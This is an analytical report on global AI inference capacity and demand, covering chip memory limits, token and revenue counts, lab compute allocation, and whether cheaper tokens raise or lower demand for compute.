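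Reaching that limit requires keeping every cache until the agent's next step, which may come minutes later if the agent is running a program. Quilici and colleagues compared servers with B300 and B200 chips, which differ mainly in memory. With 384 agent sessions running at once, the B300 server read 91% of the input it needed from high-bandwidth memory. The B200 server, which had room for about half as many tokens, read 73% from high-bandwidth memory with 196 sessions and nearly another 20% from slower, ordinary memory.

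When a cache doesn't fit anywhere, the chips have to recalculate it. The storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one eight-chip B300 server for eight hours. According to Nexithon Technologies, 60% of the prefill work was recalculation of text the server had already processed. With shared flash storage added for the caches, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. WEKA sells this kind of storage and had a strong incentive to choose a test that favoured it, but the result suggests that some operators could serve many more agents without buying another AI chip.

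### What the world total leaves out

Kimi K2.6 is smaller and less capable than the models most in demand. Epoch AI scored it at 152 on its index of model capabilities, close to GPT-5 from August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, but Quilici and colleagues think the open-weight Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. If the number of weights used for each token grew in proportion to total size, the same racks would produce little more than a third as many tokens on short requests as with Kimi K2.6.

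The estimate also covers only 40% of the world's AI compute. If the rest were equally good at inference, the totals would be two and a half times as high. That is a fair assumption for some of the rest. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) finds that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs match or beat the GB300 on cost per token. But much of the remaining compute is in older chips such as the H100, which are poor at running large models with long inputs.

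The estimate can't determine the world's capacity to within a factor of two or three, because these corrections are too large and uncertain. Input length has a larger effect than any of them, so a shift from chat to agents could use up several years of growth in the number of chips.

### Why serving capacity can outgrow raw compute

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing speed was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and its memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits how fast token output can grow, and when Epoch AI modelled short and long requests, it found little difference between them. It therefore projected that the number of tokens the world could produce, for a model and input of fixed size, would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

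Its November estimate for agents was higher. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times, while computing speed had grown only 2.6 times. Over three years, growth of 2.6 times a year compounds to 18-fold, 3.4 times to 39-fold and 4.6 times to 97-fold.

The higher figure comes from a new unit. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and of communication between chips as well as calculation speed. The index gives each type of chip a score for how much of a fixed agent workload it can serve, with the GB300 as the unit. Multiplying the scores by chip sales gives the world's capacity:

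capacity in GB300-equivalents = the sum, over all chip types, of (chips sold × capacity per chip / capacity of one GB300)

A GB300 calculates about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, but it can serve about 25 times as much agent work. A million H100s therefore equal about 400,000 GB300s in calculation speed, but only about 40,000 in the agent work they can serve.

Much of this gap comes from memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500. The remaining 140 gigabytes can hold about 31 KV caches of 128,000 tokens, or four per chip. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes left after loading the same weights, enough for roughly 4,500 caches, or 62 per chip. The newer chip can therefore serve about 16 times as many users each time it reads the weights.

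Connecting more chips together also helps, because they can share one copy of the weights. According to Nexithon Technologies, a 72-chip GB300 rack has about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip on the index as an eight-chip B300 server, which uses the same generation of processor.

Direct measurements also show large gaps between chip generations. In a benchmark reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, while each H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, supported 1.4. Per megawatt, the GB300 supported about 24 times as many agents.

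The advantage is smaller when the model fits easily on older chips. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights. With MiniMax M3, a model of similar size, eight-chip servers were better value than 72-chip racks. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how agent workloads vary widely in the memory and bandwidth they need per unit of calculation. An index built on one set of workloads will therefore overstate how useful some chips are for other workloads. The figure of 4.6 applies to agents, and capacity for short chats has probably grown more slowly.

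### Why that pace should slow

Li attributes most of the extra growth to newer chips and expects the pace to slow. Replacing older chips raises capacity per unit of compute, but only until the older chips make up a small part of the total. Suppose the world has only H100s and GB300s, and that each unit of compute in a GB300 can serve ten times as much agent work as one in an H100. If GB300s go from 35% to 70% of all compute in a year, average capacity per unit of compute rises 1.76 times, which is about the ratio of 4.6 to 2.6. Going from 70% to 100% the next year would raise it only 1.37 times, so total growth would fall to about 3.6 times that year and 2.6 times a year after that.

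A new generation of chips, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, could start the process again. But a tenfold jump in agent capacity per unit of compute would be hard to repeat, because the GB300 has already fixed most of the severe memory shortage that limited the H100 on today's largest models.

Better software can also raise the capacity of chips that operators already own. Nutanix's *Measuring AI Performance Shifts to API* cites a benchmark in which GB300 systems produced 2.77 times as many tokens per chip as they had six months earlier, almost entirely because of software. Such large gains are most likely soon after a chip comes out, while engineers are still learning to use it. Epoch AI's projection of 3.4-fold annual growth excludes these gains, so it could be too low for a few years even if hardware improves no faster than expected.

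### The share that serves customers

All these totals apply only if the chips do nothing but serve users, but AI labs also need them to train models and run experiments. According to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for things other than inference and training runs, mainly research experiments. Inference accounted for about a quarter of its compute spending that year, and for about half of the compute it used by 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that labs devote half or more of their compute to inference, which fits the later figure.

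The share of compute used for inference may now be falling again. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in August 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued that labs are moving compute from inference to research. He linked the shift to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. A lab that expects this has a reason to give up some revenue now for a better model later.

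High margins let labs spare compute for research. Dylan Patel put the cost of compute at $10–15 million a year per megawatt and said that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt of inference. If compute cost $12.5 million per megawatt, a lab earning $50 million could pay for all its compute, though not salaries or other expenses, by using a quarter of it to serve customers. If it earned $25 million per megawatt, it would need half. Patel also pointed out that labs were holding back their strongest models for safety reasons, which could lower revenue per megawatt and limit how much compute they can spare for research.

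Research at AI labs uses more and more inference. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured how much OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay. These agents run on the same kinds of chips as customers' agents, but nobody outside the company can buy the tokens they produce. A lab can therefore report rapid growth in inference while the capacity it offers to customers grows much more slowly.

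If labs shifted compute towards research, their capacity to serve customers would still grow, but more slowly. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI's compute would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 5 by the end of the year. If a lab's total compute tripled while the share serving customers fell from 50% to 35%, the compute serving customers would still roughly double. Labs can reverse the shift far faster than anyone can build a chip factory. A lab that divides its compute equally between customers and research could increase the compute serving customers by 50% by moving half of its research chips to inference. Whether it does so depends on what customers will pay and how much the lab fears falling behind its rivals.

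## How much inference people and companies will want

In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, an interview with Azeem Azhar of the research firm Exponential View, the interviewer points out that demand is much harder for outsiders to observe than chip sales, capital spending and construction. Analysts can't count the tokens people would have bought if prices had been lower or models better.

A figure for demand means little unless it specifies a price and a model. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, including the input they require, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. One company could therefore use five times as many tokens as another on the same budget.

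Sales also understate demand when the seller has run out of capacity. Google's CEO, Pichai (2026), told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was still "supply constrained". Google served fewer tokens that quarter than its customers wanted, and nobody outside the company knows how many fewer.

The hardest thing to predict is what future models will be able to do. In *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, Ding used data up to mid-2025 and saw growth in chatbot users stalling. Ding expected the compute needed for language models to roughly double in 2026, and image and video generation to account for more than half of all AI demand by about the end of that year. Use of coding agents then grew rapidly. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You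 and Bye, 2026). This doesn't prove Ding's forecast wrong, because it was a forecast of computation rather than revenue. But a forecast that relies on the number of users will miss a sudden jump in how much each user consumes.

### Counting the tokens served

Google has published figures for longer than most companies. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives its monthly total across all products as 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The latest total is 1.2 billion tokens a second, the figure Epoch AI uses. It very likely includes input tokens, and if there are eight of those for every output token, Google's models generate only about 130 million tokens a second. Many of these are probably in the summaries above search results, which people receive without asking or paying for them. Google could produce those summaries with small models,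 so the total is a poor guide to how much frontier capacity people want.

Epoch AI estimated that Google's token volume was growing about tenfold a year. Volume rose fiftyfold in the first year and sevenfold in the second, according to Google's own figures. The investor Tunguz noticed a slowdown in autumn 2025. Google's monthly total had been rising by about 250 trillion tokens each month between May and July, but then rose by only 107 trillion a month. The increases recovered to an average of about 270 trillion a month between October 2025 and May 2026. The monthly total grew by a factor of 2.5 over those seven months, equivalent to a factor of 4.7 a year.

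Google's sales to developers and companies have grown at almost the same rate. They buy through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software call the model directly. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, lists Google's API traffic by quarter: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then just over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion. Traffic grew to about 4.5 times its earlier level in a year, while the consumer app's monthly users grew by only 54%.

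Both rates are well below ten. But a company that has run out of capacity can't serve more tokens until it gets more chips or uses the ones it has more efficiently. Google's growth of 4.5 times a year may therefore reflect its supply as much as its customers' demand.

Estimates for the whole world are higher and vary widely. Epoch AI cites an Exponential View estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, and again puts growth at around tenfold a year. Exponential View's June 2026 report, as summarised in The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, puts the total at more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month, or over 11 billion a second, growing 14-fold a year. The investment newsletter I/O Fund quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate less than a fifth as large and compares it with another count of 11 quadrillion.

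| Count | Tokens a month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Google alone, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | Google |
| World, Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | 5.6 quadrillion | I/O Fund |
| World, rival count | 11 quadrillion | I/O Fund |
| World, Exponential View, earlier estimate | 13 quadrillion | Epoch AI |
| World, Exponential View, mid-2026 | Over 30 quadrillion | The Business Engineer |

Goldman estimates that Google handles 57% of the world's tokens, while Exponential View's latest estimate is about 11%. The estimates are only a month or two apart, far too little to explain the gap, so they must differ in what they count or in how they estimate the traffic of companies that publish no figures. It is therefore safer to use a growth rate from one organisation's series than to compare totals from two organisations.

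Some of the gap between Google's growth and the world's could be real. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the combined share of tokens going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% in a year as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax gained, according to The Business Engineer. If other buyers switched too, world traffic would have grown faster than Google's. But OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, and it handled only about 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to the venture capital firm a16z, when OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion and Google's about 10 trillion.

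Token counts can also rise much faster than the number of tasks. In a commentary on OpenRouter's data, Exponential View (2025) notes that the average prompt quadrupled to over 6,000 tokens in less than a year, while answers tripled in length. The extra text came mostly from software that feeds a model its own earlier work. If total tokens grow tenfold while each request becomes four times as long, the number of requests grows only 2.5-fold. Much of the added input is repeated text, which takes little compute to process.

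Exponential View has tried to correct for this by counting only output tokens and multiplying them by a score for the model's ability. Between January 2025 and April 2026, total tokens grew about 39-fold and output tokens about 30-fold. Output tokens adjusted for ability grew between 33-fold and 59-fold, depending on which index supplied the scores. Such a wide range is a reason to treat the method with caution. Ability indexes have no natural unit, so a model that scores 158 isn't 41% more useful than one that scores 112.

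### From software engineers to the world

Epoch AI also estimated demand from the bottom up, starting with software engineers, who use AI most intensively. In a mid-2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 47% of developers used AI every day. Applying that share to about 30 million software engineers gives 14.1 million daily users.

Two companies supply the figures for how much each one might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million per person per day. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, which makes about 1 million output tokens a day. At Apple, some engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI rounds the results to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second:

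| | All use as much as Meta's staff | All spend Apple's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per engineer per day | 1 million | 25 million |
| Output tokens per day, all 14.1 million | 14 trillion | 353 trillion |
| Output tokens per second | 163 million | 4.1 billion |
| Yearly cost at Kimi K2.6 prices | $62 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The last row is calculated from Epoch AI's figure of 25 million tokens for $300, and it makes the upper estimate hard to believe as a measure of demand at current prices. Exponential View estimates that in mid-2026 customers were paying for all generative AI at a rate of about $175 billion a year. For the upper estimate to be right, engineers alone would have to spend almost nine times that. Apple's $300 is also a spending limit for some of its engineers, and Epoch AI doesn't report how much they actually spend.

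Other companies set much lower limits. Uber allows up to $1,500 per engineer per month, while Apple's limit would come to $6,300 over 21 working days. According to The Business Engineer, Uber's limit puts it in the top tenth of 70,000 US businesses for AI spending per employee. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, that limit buys about 800,000 output tokens a day, slightly less than Meta's average. The lower estimate therefore assumes that every daily user either has a budget few employers offer or uses cheaper models.

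Meta's staff are unusually heavy users too, at about 2 trillion tokens a day. According to Pichai, fewer than 500 of Google Cloud's customers used 1 trillion in the whole year to July 2026, although large companies often buy from several suppliers. If a tenth of the 14.1 million engineers used as much per person as Meta's staff and the rest used a tenth of that, they would need about 31 million output tokens a second, less than a fifth of the lower estimate.

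Comparing the estimates with actual traffic leads to a similar conclusion. At 25 input tokens for each output token, the lower estimate is about 4 billion tokens a second in total, which is most of the 5 billion in Exponential View's earlier worldwide count. The upper estimate is 106 billion, about nine times the count for mid-2026.

However, some of the assumptions are too low. Meta's average covers all its staff, including many who write no code, so its engineers probably use more than 1 million output tokens a day. The survey is from mid-2025, and Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, though that figure is not limited to programmers. The estimates also leave out other professions. The lower estimate is best read as what engineers might use if today's heavy use became normal. The upper one would require either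 much cheaper tokens or agents that earn their employers far more than they do now.

### What revenue adds

Revenue has an advantage over token counts as a measure of demand, because customers rarely pay for output they don't want. According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August of that year. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and its pace in 2026 is equivalent to a factor of 7.5 a year.

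Anthropic accounts for most of the acceleration. Its annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Growth may have slowed a little during 2026. The two labs' combined annualised revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, then took around four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the reported dates and amounts are too uncertain to take literally.

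Slower revenue growth is weak evidence that demand is growing more slowly, because a lab may have cut its prices or run short of capacity. If the average price per token fell by 10% and revenue stayed the same, customers would be buying 11% more tokens.

Accounting methods also make revenue a less reliable measure of demand. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year. Evans (2026), in *31 June 2026*, explains that Anthropic multiplies revenue from its last 28 days by 13, so a single $100 million purchase would add $1.3 billion to the annualised figure. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic on the same cloud and spends the same amount, the two labs' combined revenue therefore rises without any increase in demand.

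Another problem with adding up companies' revenues is that it counts some spending more than once. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a coding tool, the toolmaker pays $60 of it to a lab, and the lab pays $30 to a cloud company. Their revenues add up to $190, but the customer spent only $100. Exponential View built financial models of more than 1,000 companies to remove this double counting, and estimated true spending at $110 billion for the year to June 2026.

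Even perfect accounts wouldn't show how much compute customers need. Dwarkesh Patel observes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while labs' compute has only tripled. Higher margins, more expensive compute or a larger share of compute going to customers must explain the difference. Margins could explain nearly all of it. Patel puts Anthropic's margin at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% for running its Fable model in 2026. At a 40% margin, a dollar of revenue uses 60 cents of compute, and at 80% it uses 20 cents. A company whose margin rose that much could triple its revenue without spending more on inference, and could increase revenue tenfold with only 3.3 times the spending.

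Anthropic's compute spending fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes research and training, and the 80% margin is Patel's guess for one model. Still, when Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold, its demand for chips probably grew three- or fourfold.

For free products, the error is in the opposite direction. Google's search summaries use chips without earning any token revenue. Revenue per token has been falling across the industry since 2023, so tokens have grown faster than revenue. At Anthropic, revenue has grown faster than compute.

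The size of the world economy limits how long revenue can grow this fast. The two labs' combined revenue is already about one-thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years, as You and Bye calculate, and if it grew tenfold every year, it would take three. Growth in spending must slow well before then, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. The number of tokens could keep rising quickly for longer, because the price per token can fall.

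### What could speed demand up

Agents use many more tokens per task than chats do, so moving a small share of tasks to agents can greatly increase the total number of tokens used. If 5% of tasks go to agents and each uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat, the ratio Bai and colleagues measured for coding, agents account for 98% of all tokens. Raising their share of tasks to 15% would almost triple the total. A shift of about this size may already be under way. On OpenRouter, the share of prompts that lead the model to use a tool, such as running a program, rose from about 5% in January 2026 to about 15% by mid-year.

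Demand has plenty of room to grow. PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research firm, estimates that AI could affect about $20 trillion of work and that agents handle only about 1% of it. Goldman Sachs expects agents to account for over 80% of the nearly 120 quadrillion tokens a month it forecasts for mid-2030. That total is 21 times the bank's estimate for May 2026, which implies that usage will slightly more than double each year on average, far slower growth than in any recent count.

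AI labs are among the fastest-growing users of inference. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling every month. That can't continue for long, since a year of it would multiply their use by 4,096. But if internal use started at 1% of a lab's inference, just six months of doubling would bring it to 64% of the lab's original total. A lab may be willing to turn customers away if it expects a better model in return, so ordinary budgets don't limit this demand.

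Continued growth depends partly on new abilities opening up new uses. Progress, in which models learn to do more, is distinct from diffusion, in which people adopt what models can already do (You and Bye). Diffusion usually slows after a few years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, but it grew only threefold in 2024. Growth from coding agents could slow in the same way. But if later models can take on large projects or most office work, each advance could start a new wave of adoption before the last one has finished.

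Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once, supplying as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. If all of these agents wrote software, together they would work 5 to 24 hours for every hour worked by human engineers. Coding alone may not provide enough work for that many agents, in which case demand will have to come from other kinds of work.

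### What could hold it back

Companies could decide that they are spending too much. *The State of AI, 2026* (Alberto, 2026) places them somewhere between excitement about a new technology and asking what it costs. Most can afford far more than they spend now. If all 5,000 of Uber's engineers reached their AI spending limit, the company would pay $90 million a year, about 0.6% of the $14 billion it spends on staff. The limit therefore reflects what Uber expects to gain more than what it can pay. About 70% of the benefits that large US companies claim from AI concern cost, speed or volume of work, and only 6% concern higher revenue.

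Some of today's use may be experimentation. In the early dot-com years, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Hanchen Li compares this with tokens bought from budgets for trying out AI, which could disappear in a downturn. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, raises a similar doubt about the $30 billion that customers spent in the first quarter of 2026. They may find AI useful now, or they may be learning to use it in case later models are much better, and DeLong thinks nobody knows which. If they are learning, their spending depends on continued progress and could fall quickly after a disappointing year.

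In *Portents Of Doom*, the blogger DSHR (2026) goes further and argues that AI companies inflated demand with subsidised prices they can no longer afford. This could be true of flat-fee subscriptions, but it fits badly with Patel's figures for Anthropic, which imply that the company's models already earned more in 2025 than they cost to run. If the subsidies go mainly to heavy subscribers, ending them would reduce those subscribers' use without affecting companies that already pay by the token.

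Patel calculates that if an H100 could do the job of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current price. A reader replied that this reasoning works best for software, where an agent can write, run and correct code without leaving the computer. Even a very capable model can't speed up work that has to wait for the physical world, such as trials of a new drug in people.

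Suppose AI cuts the time needed to design a drug from a year to a day, but a company can afford to test only three drugs a year. After the third design, more tokens are useful only if they help the company choose which drugs to test. Because failed trials are expensive, it might still have agents examine thousands of candidates to pick three. Its demand for inference would then depend on how much each extra search improved the odds of success, and would stop growing once more searching made no difference.

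## Whether cheaper AI lowers or raises demand for compute

Whether more efficient AI lowers demand for chips depends on the size of the rebound effect and how much of the saving sellers pass on to customers.

### Where the savings come from

Developers can train a smaller model to do what only a larger one could do before. In distillation, for example, the small model learns from the large one's answers. Developers can also build mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K2.6, which use only a small part of their weights for each token.

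Storing each weight in fewer bits also saves time. Kimi's weights use 4 bits each. At 16 bits, they would take up four times as much memory, and the chips would take four times as long to fetch them. The number of bits can't fall much further, because two more halvings would leave one bit per weight, and coarse rounding makes models less accurate.

Operators also save chip time by using better serving software, such as speculative decoding, and by sending easy questions to small models. Caching matters most for agents. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), an uncached input token costs customers nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much.

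### The price of a fixed ability and the price of the best model

In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The report tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

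The price drop in that example is far faster than average, partly because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of a given score first falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from thinner margins and doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

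*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds a much slower decline using a broader index of quality-adjusted posted prices for 3,208 models. The index roughly halved in a year, while the posted price of the same model fell only about 10%. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that are poor value, whereas Roodman's estimate follows the best bargain at each date. Both estimates depend on benchmarks, and excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual decline in Zhu's index by about two-thirds.

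The best model available has become more expensive to use. Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its Opus 5. Five days later, however, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%. Newer models also generate more tokens before they answer. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that found the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

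A company's costs may therefore fall sharply if it keeps an old task on the cheapest adequate model, but they may rise if it always buys the best model. More of the money goes to the best models. Dubach reports that open-weight models handle 19% of companies' tokens but account for only 4% of their spending.

### When the rebound outweighs the saving

Suppose the price per token falls by a factor of k and the price elasticity of demand is e, ignoring the minus sign. Then:

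token use grows by a factor of k^e

spending grows by a factor of k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

When the price falls, spending rises only if the elasticity, e, is greater than 1. Dubach's example of an elasticity of exactly 1 is a bank with $2 million to spend on AI contract review. If the price falls tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million. The manager would struggle to justify a bigger budget on the grounds that the product had become cheaper.

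Chip use depends on one more quantity, the number of tokens a chip produces per hour. If that grows by a factor of g, then:

chip time grows by a factor of k^e / g

If the price cut comes entirely from efficiency, g equals k, and chip time changes in proportion to spending. If sellers cut prices only by accepting thinner margins, g is 1, and every extra token needs extra chip time. The table shows both effects for a tenfold fall in price. In the last column, efficiency rises fivefold and sellers halve their markup, the ratio of price to cost.

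| Elasticity | Token use | Spending | Chip time, all from efficiency | Chip time, markup halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.3 | × 0.3 | × 0.6 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| 1.2 | × 16 | × 1.6 | × 1.6 | × 3.2 |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | × 6.3 |

A lab can also keep the savings for itself. If it doubles its efficiency and leaves its prices unchanged, customers have no reason to buy more, so serving them takes half the chip time, however sensitive they are to price. The lab may then give the spare chips to its researchers.

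The elasticity is hard to measure. Demirer and colleagues put it just above 1 in the short run and concluded there was little scope for the Jevons paradox. Their most credible estimate uses daily price differences between providers of the same model. Some of the response must come from customers switching to the cheaper provider, which doesn't increase total use, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower.

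OpenAI discounted its Terra and Luna models from 27 July to 14 August 2026, and daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* finds that most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other labs. A lab that looked only at its own sales would therefore greatly overestimate how much new demand a price cut creates.

The elasticity could be higher over several years, because people need time to find new uses. Developers who can call a model almost for free may design agents that call it hundreds of times per task. The bank might eventually check every contract against every other one, which nobody would have proposed at the old price.

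### The case that efficiency raises spending

When DeepSeek's efficient models appeared around the start of 2025, many investors expected demand for chips to fall. Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that spending on compute would rise, for two reasons. Better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. They also make AI cheaper relative to human labour, so companies that can replace labour with AI will shift spending towards AI.

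The second reason could raise demand much more. Wages and other payments to workers make up about 60% of the US economy, and computing hardware about 0.6%. If AI could do all the work people do, spending on compute could rise about 100-fold just by replacing wages.

This argument depends on AI learning to do new kinds of work, because demand for what it already does could become saturated. The cost of a calculation on ordinary computers fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, but its share then shrank even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests the market had become saturated, much as few people want a second mobile phone however little it costs. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, more efficient software would mostly reduce the number of chips needed.

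Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms became steadily more efficient. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It doesn't show how much of the increase was due to efficiency, because models also became more capable over the same period.

### The case for a sudden fall

The AI researcher Trask expects the opposite in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. Trask reasons that if a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, 90% of what the old version used was waste. Labs tolerated this waste because reaching a new ability first was worth more to them than saving money. Software also spreads much faster than hardware. Other companies can install an improvement the day after it is published, so demand for chips could drop before buyers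 can cancel their orders.

Trask estimates the remaining waste by multiplying three savings:

| Source of saving | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Using only the relevant part of a model | 4,000 | 39 million |
| Removing surplus weights | 10 | 40 |
| No longer retraining models from scratch | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All three | 140,000 | 5.5 billion |

These numbers are too speculative to use in a forecast. Trask, who calls them crude, derived the largest from the number of books in a library section and pages in a book. Long inputs also limit the saving from using fewer weights. When Kimi K2.6 processes a new input of 128,000 tokens, attention takes several times as much calculation as the work with the weights, so the saving would be only a small part of the total. An end to retraining would add to the supply of inference, because labs could use their training chips to serve customers.

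The argument about speed is stronger, and it works with savings far smaller than a millionfold. Suppose a published method cut chip time per token tenfold, and every provider adopted it within a month. Customers could not find ten times as much work for their models in that time, so many chips would sit idle. If token use then grew 4.6-fold a year, as Google's API traffic recently has, filling the same number of chips again would take about 18 months.

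For this to happen, the method would have to work on the models people use most, and its inventors would have to publish it. Frontier labs usually keep such methods secret, in which case the saving goes mainly to one company. Most savings have also come in smaller steps. Trask credits DeepSeek with a 25-fold to 50-fold efficiency gain over older designs, yet chip rental had become a seller's market within about a year of its breakthrough.

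### What customers did in late 2026

Comparisons over long periods appear to support the view that cheaper AI raises demand for compute. Fortune (2026) reports that token prices have fallen more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls this the Jevons paradox in action. But the two changes cover different periods, and models improved greatly during both.

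Monthly figures look less favourable. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), customers used 79% more paid tokens in November than in October. The average price fell 39%, and spending rose only 8%, after growing 40% the month before. For changes this large, the elasticity has to be worked out with logarithms:

e = ln(1.79) / −ln(0.61) = 0.582 / 0.494 ≈ 1.2

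EconoTimes published these figures on 26 November, before the month was over, and named no source. They probably come from OpenRouter. Two days later, EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) presented OpenRouter's data as an extension of the first article and gave the same elasticity, 1.2, for the fourth quarter up to mid-November. The data leave out subscriptions, free models and everything customers buy directly from labs.

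The result also depends heavily on the period and the group of customers. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer. The last column below applies the same formula to each set of figures, with average price calculated as spending divided by tokens.

| Customers and period | Tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
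| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | × 85 | × 29 | 4.1 |
| OpenRouter, early January to late November 2026 | × 52 | × 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Probably OpenRouter, October to November 2026 | × 1.79 | × 1.08 | 1.2 |
| OpenRouter, four weeks to mid-November 2026 | × 1.39 | × 1.00 | 1.0 |

The elasticity on OpenRouter is closer to 1 than to zero, although Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes it as falling ever closer to zero. At an elasticity of zero, lower prices would not have increased token use, and spending would have fallen by more than a quarter in those four weeks.

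These figures don't separate the extra use caused by lower prices from the growth that was happening anyway as companies adopted agents and models improved. Suppose demand would have grown 10% in November with no change in price, which is slower than Google's recent growth. Lower prices would then explain a rise of only 63%, and the elasticity would be just under 1. If demand would have grown 20% anyway, the elasticity would be about 0.8. A small difference in this unknown growth rate can therefore determine whether the rebound outweighs the saving.

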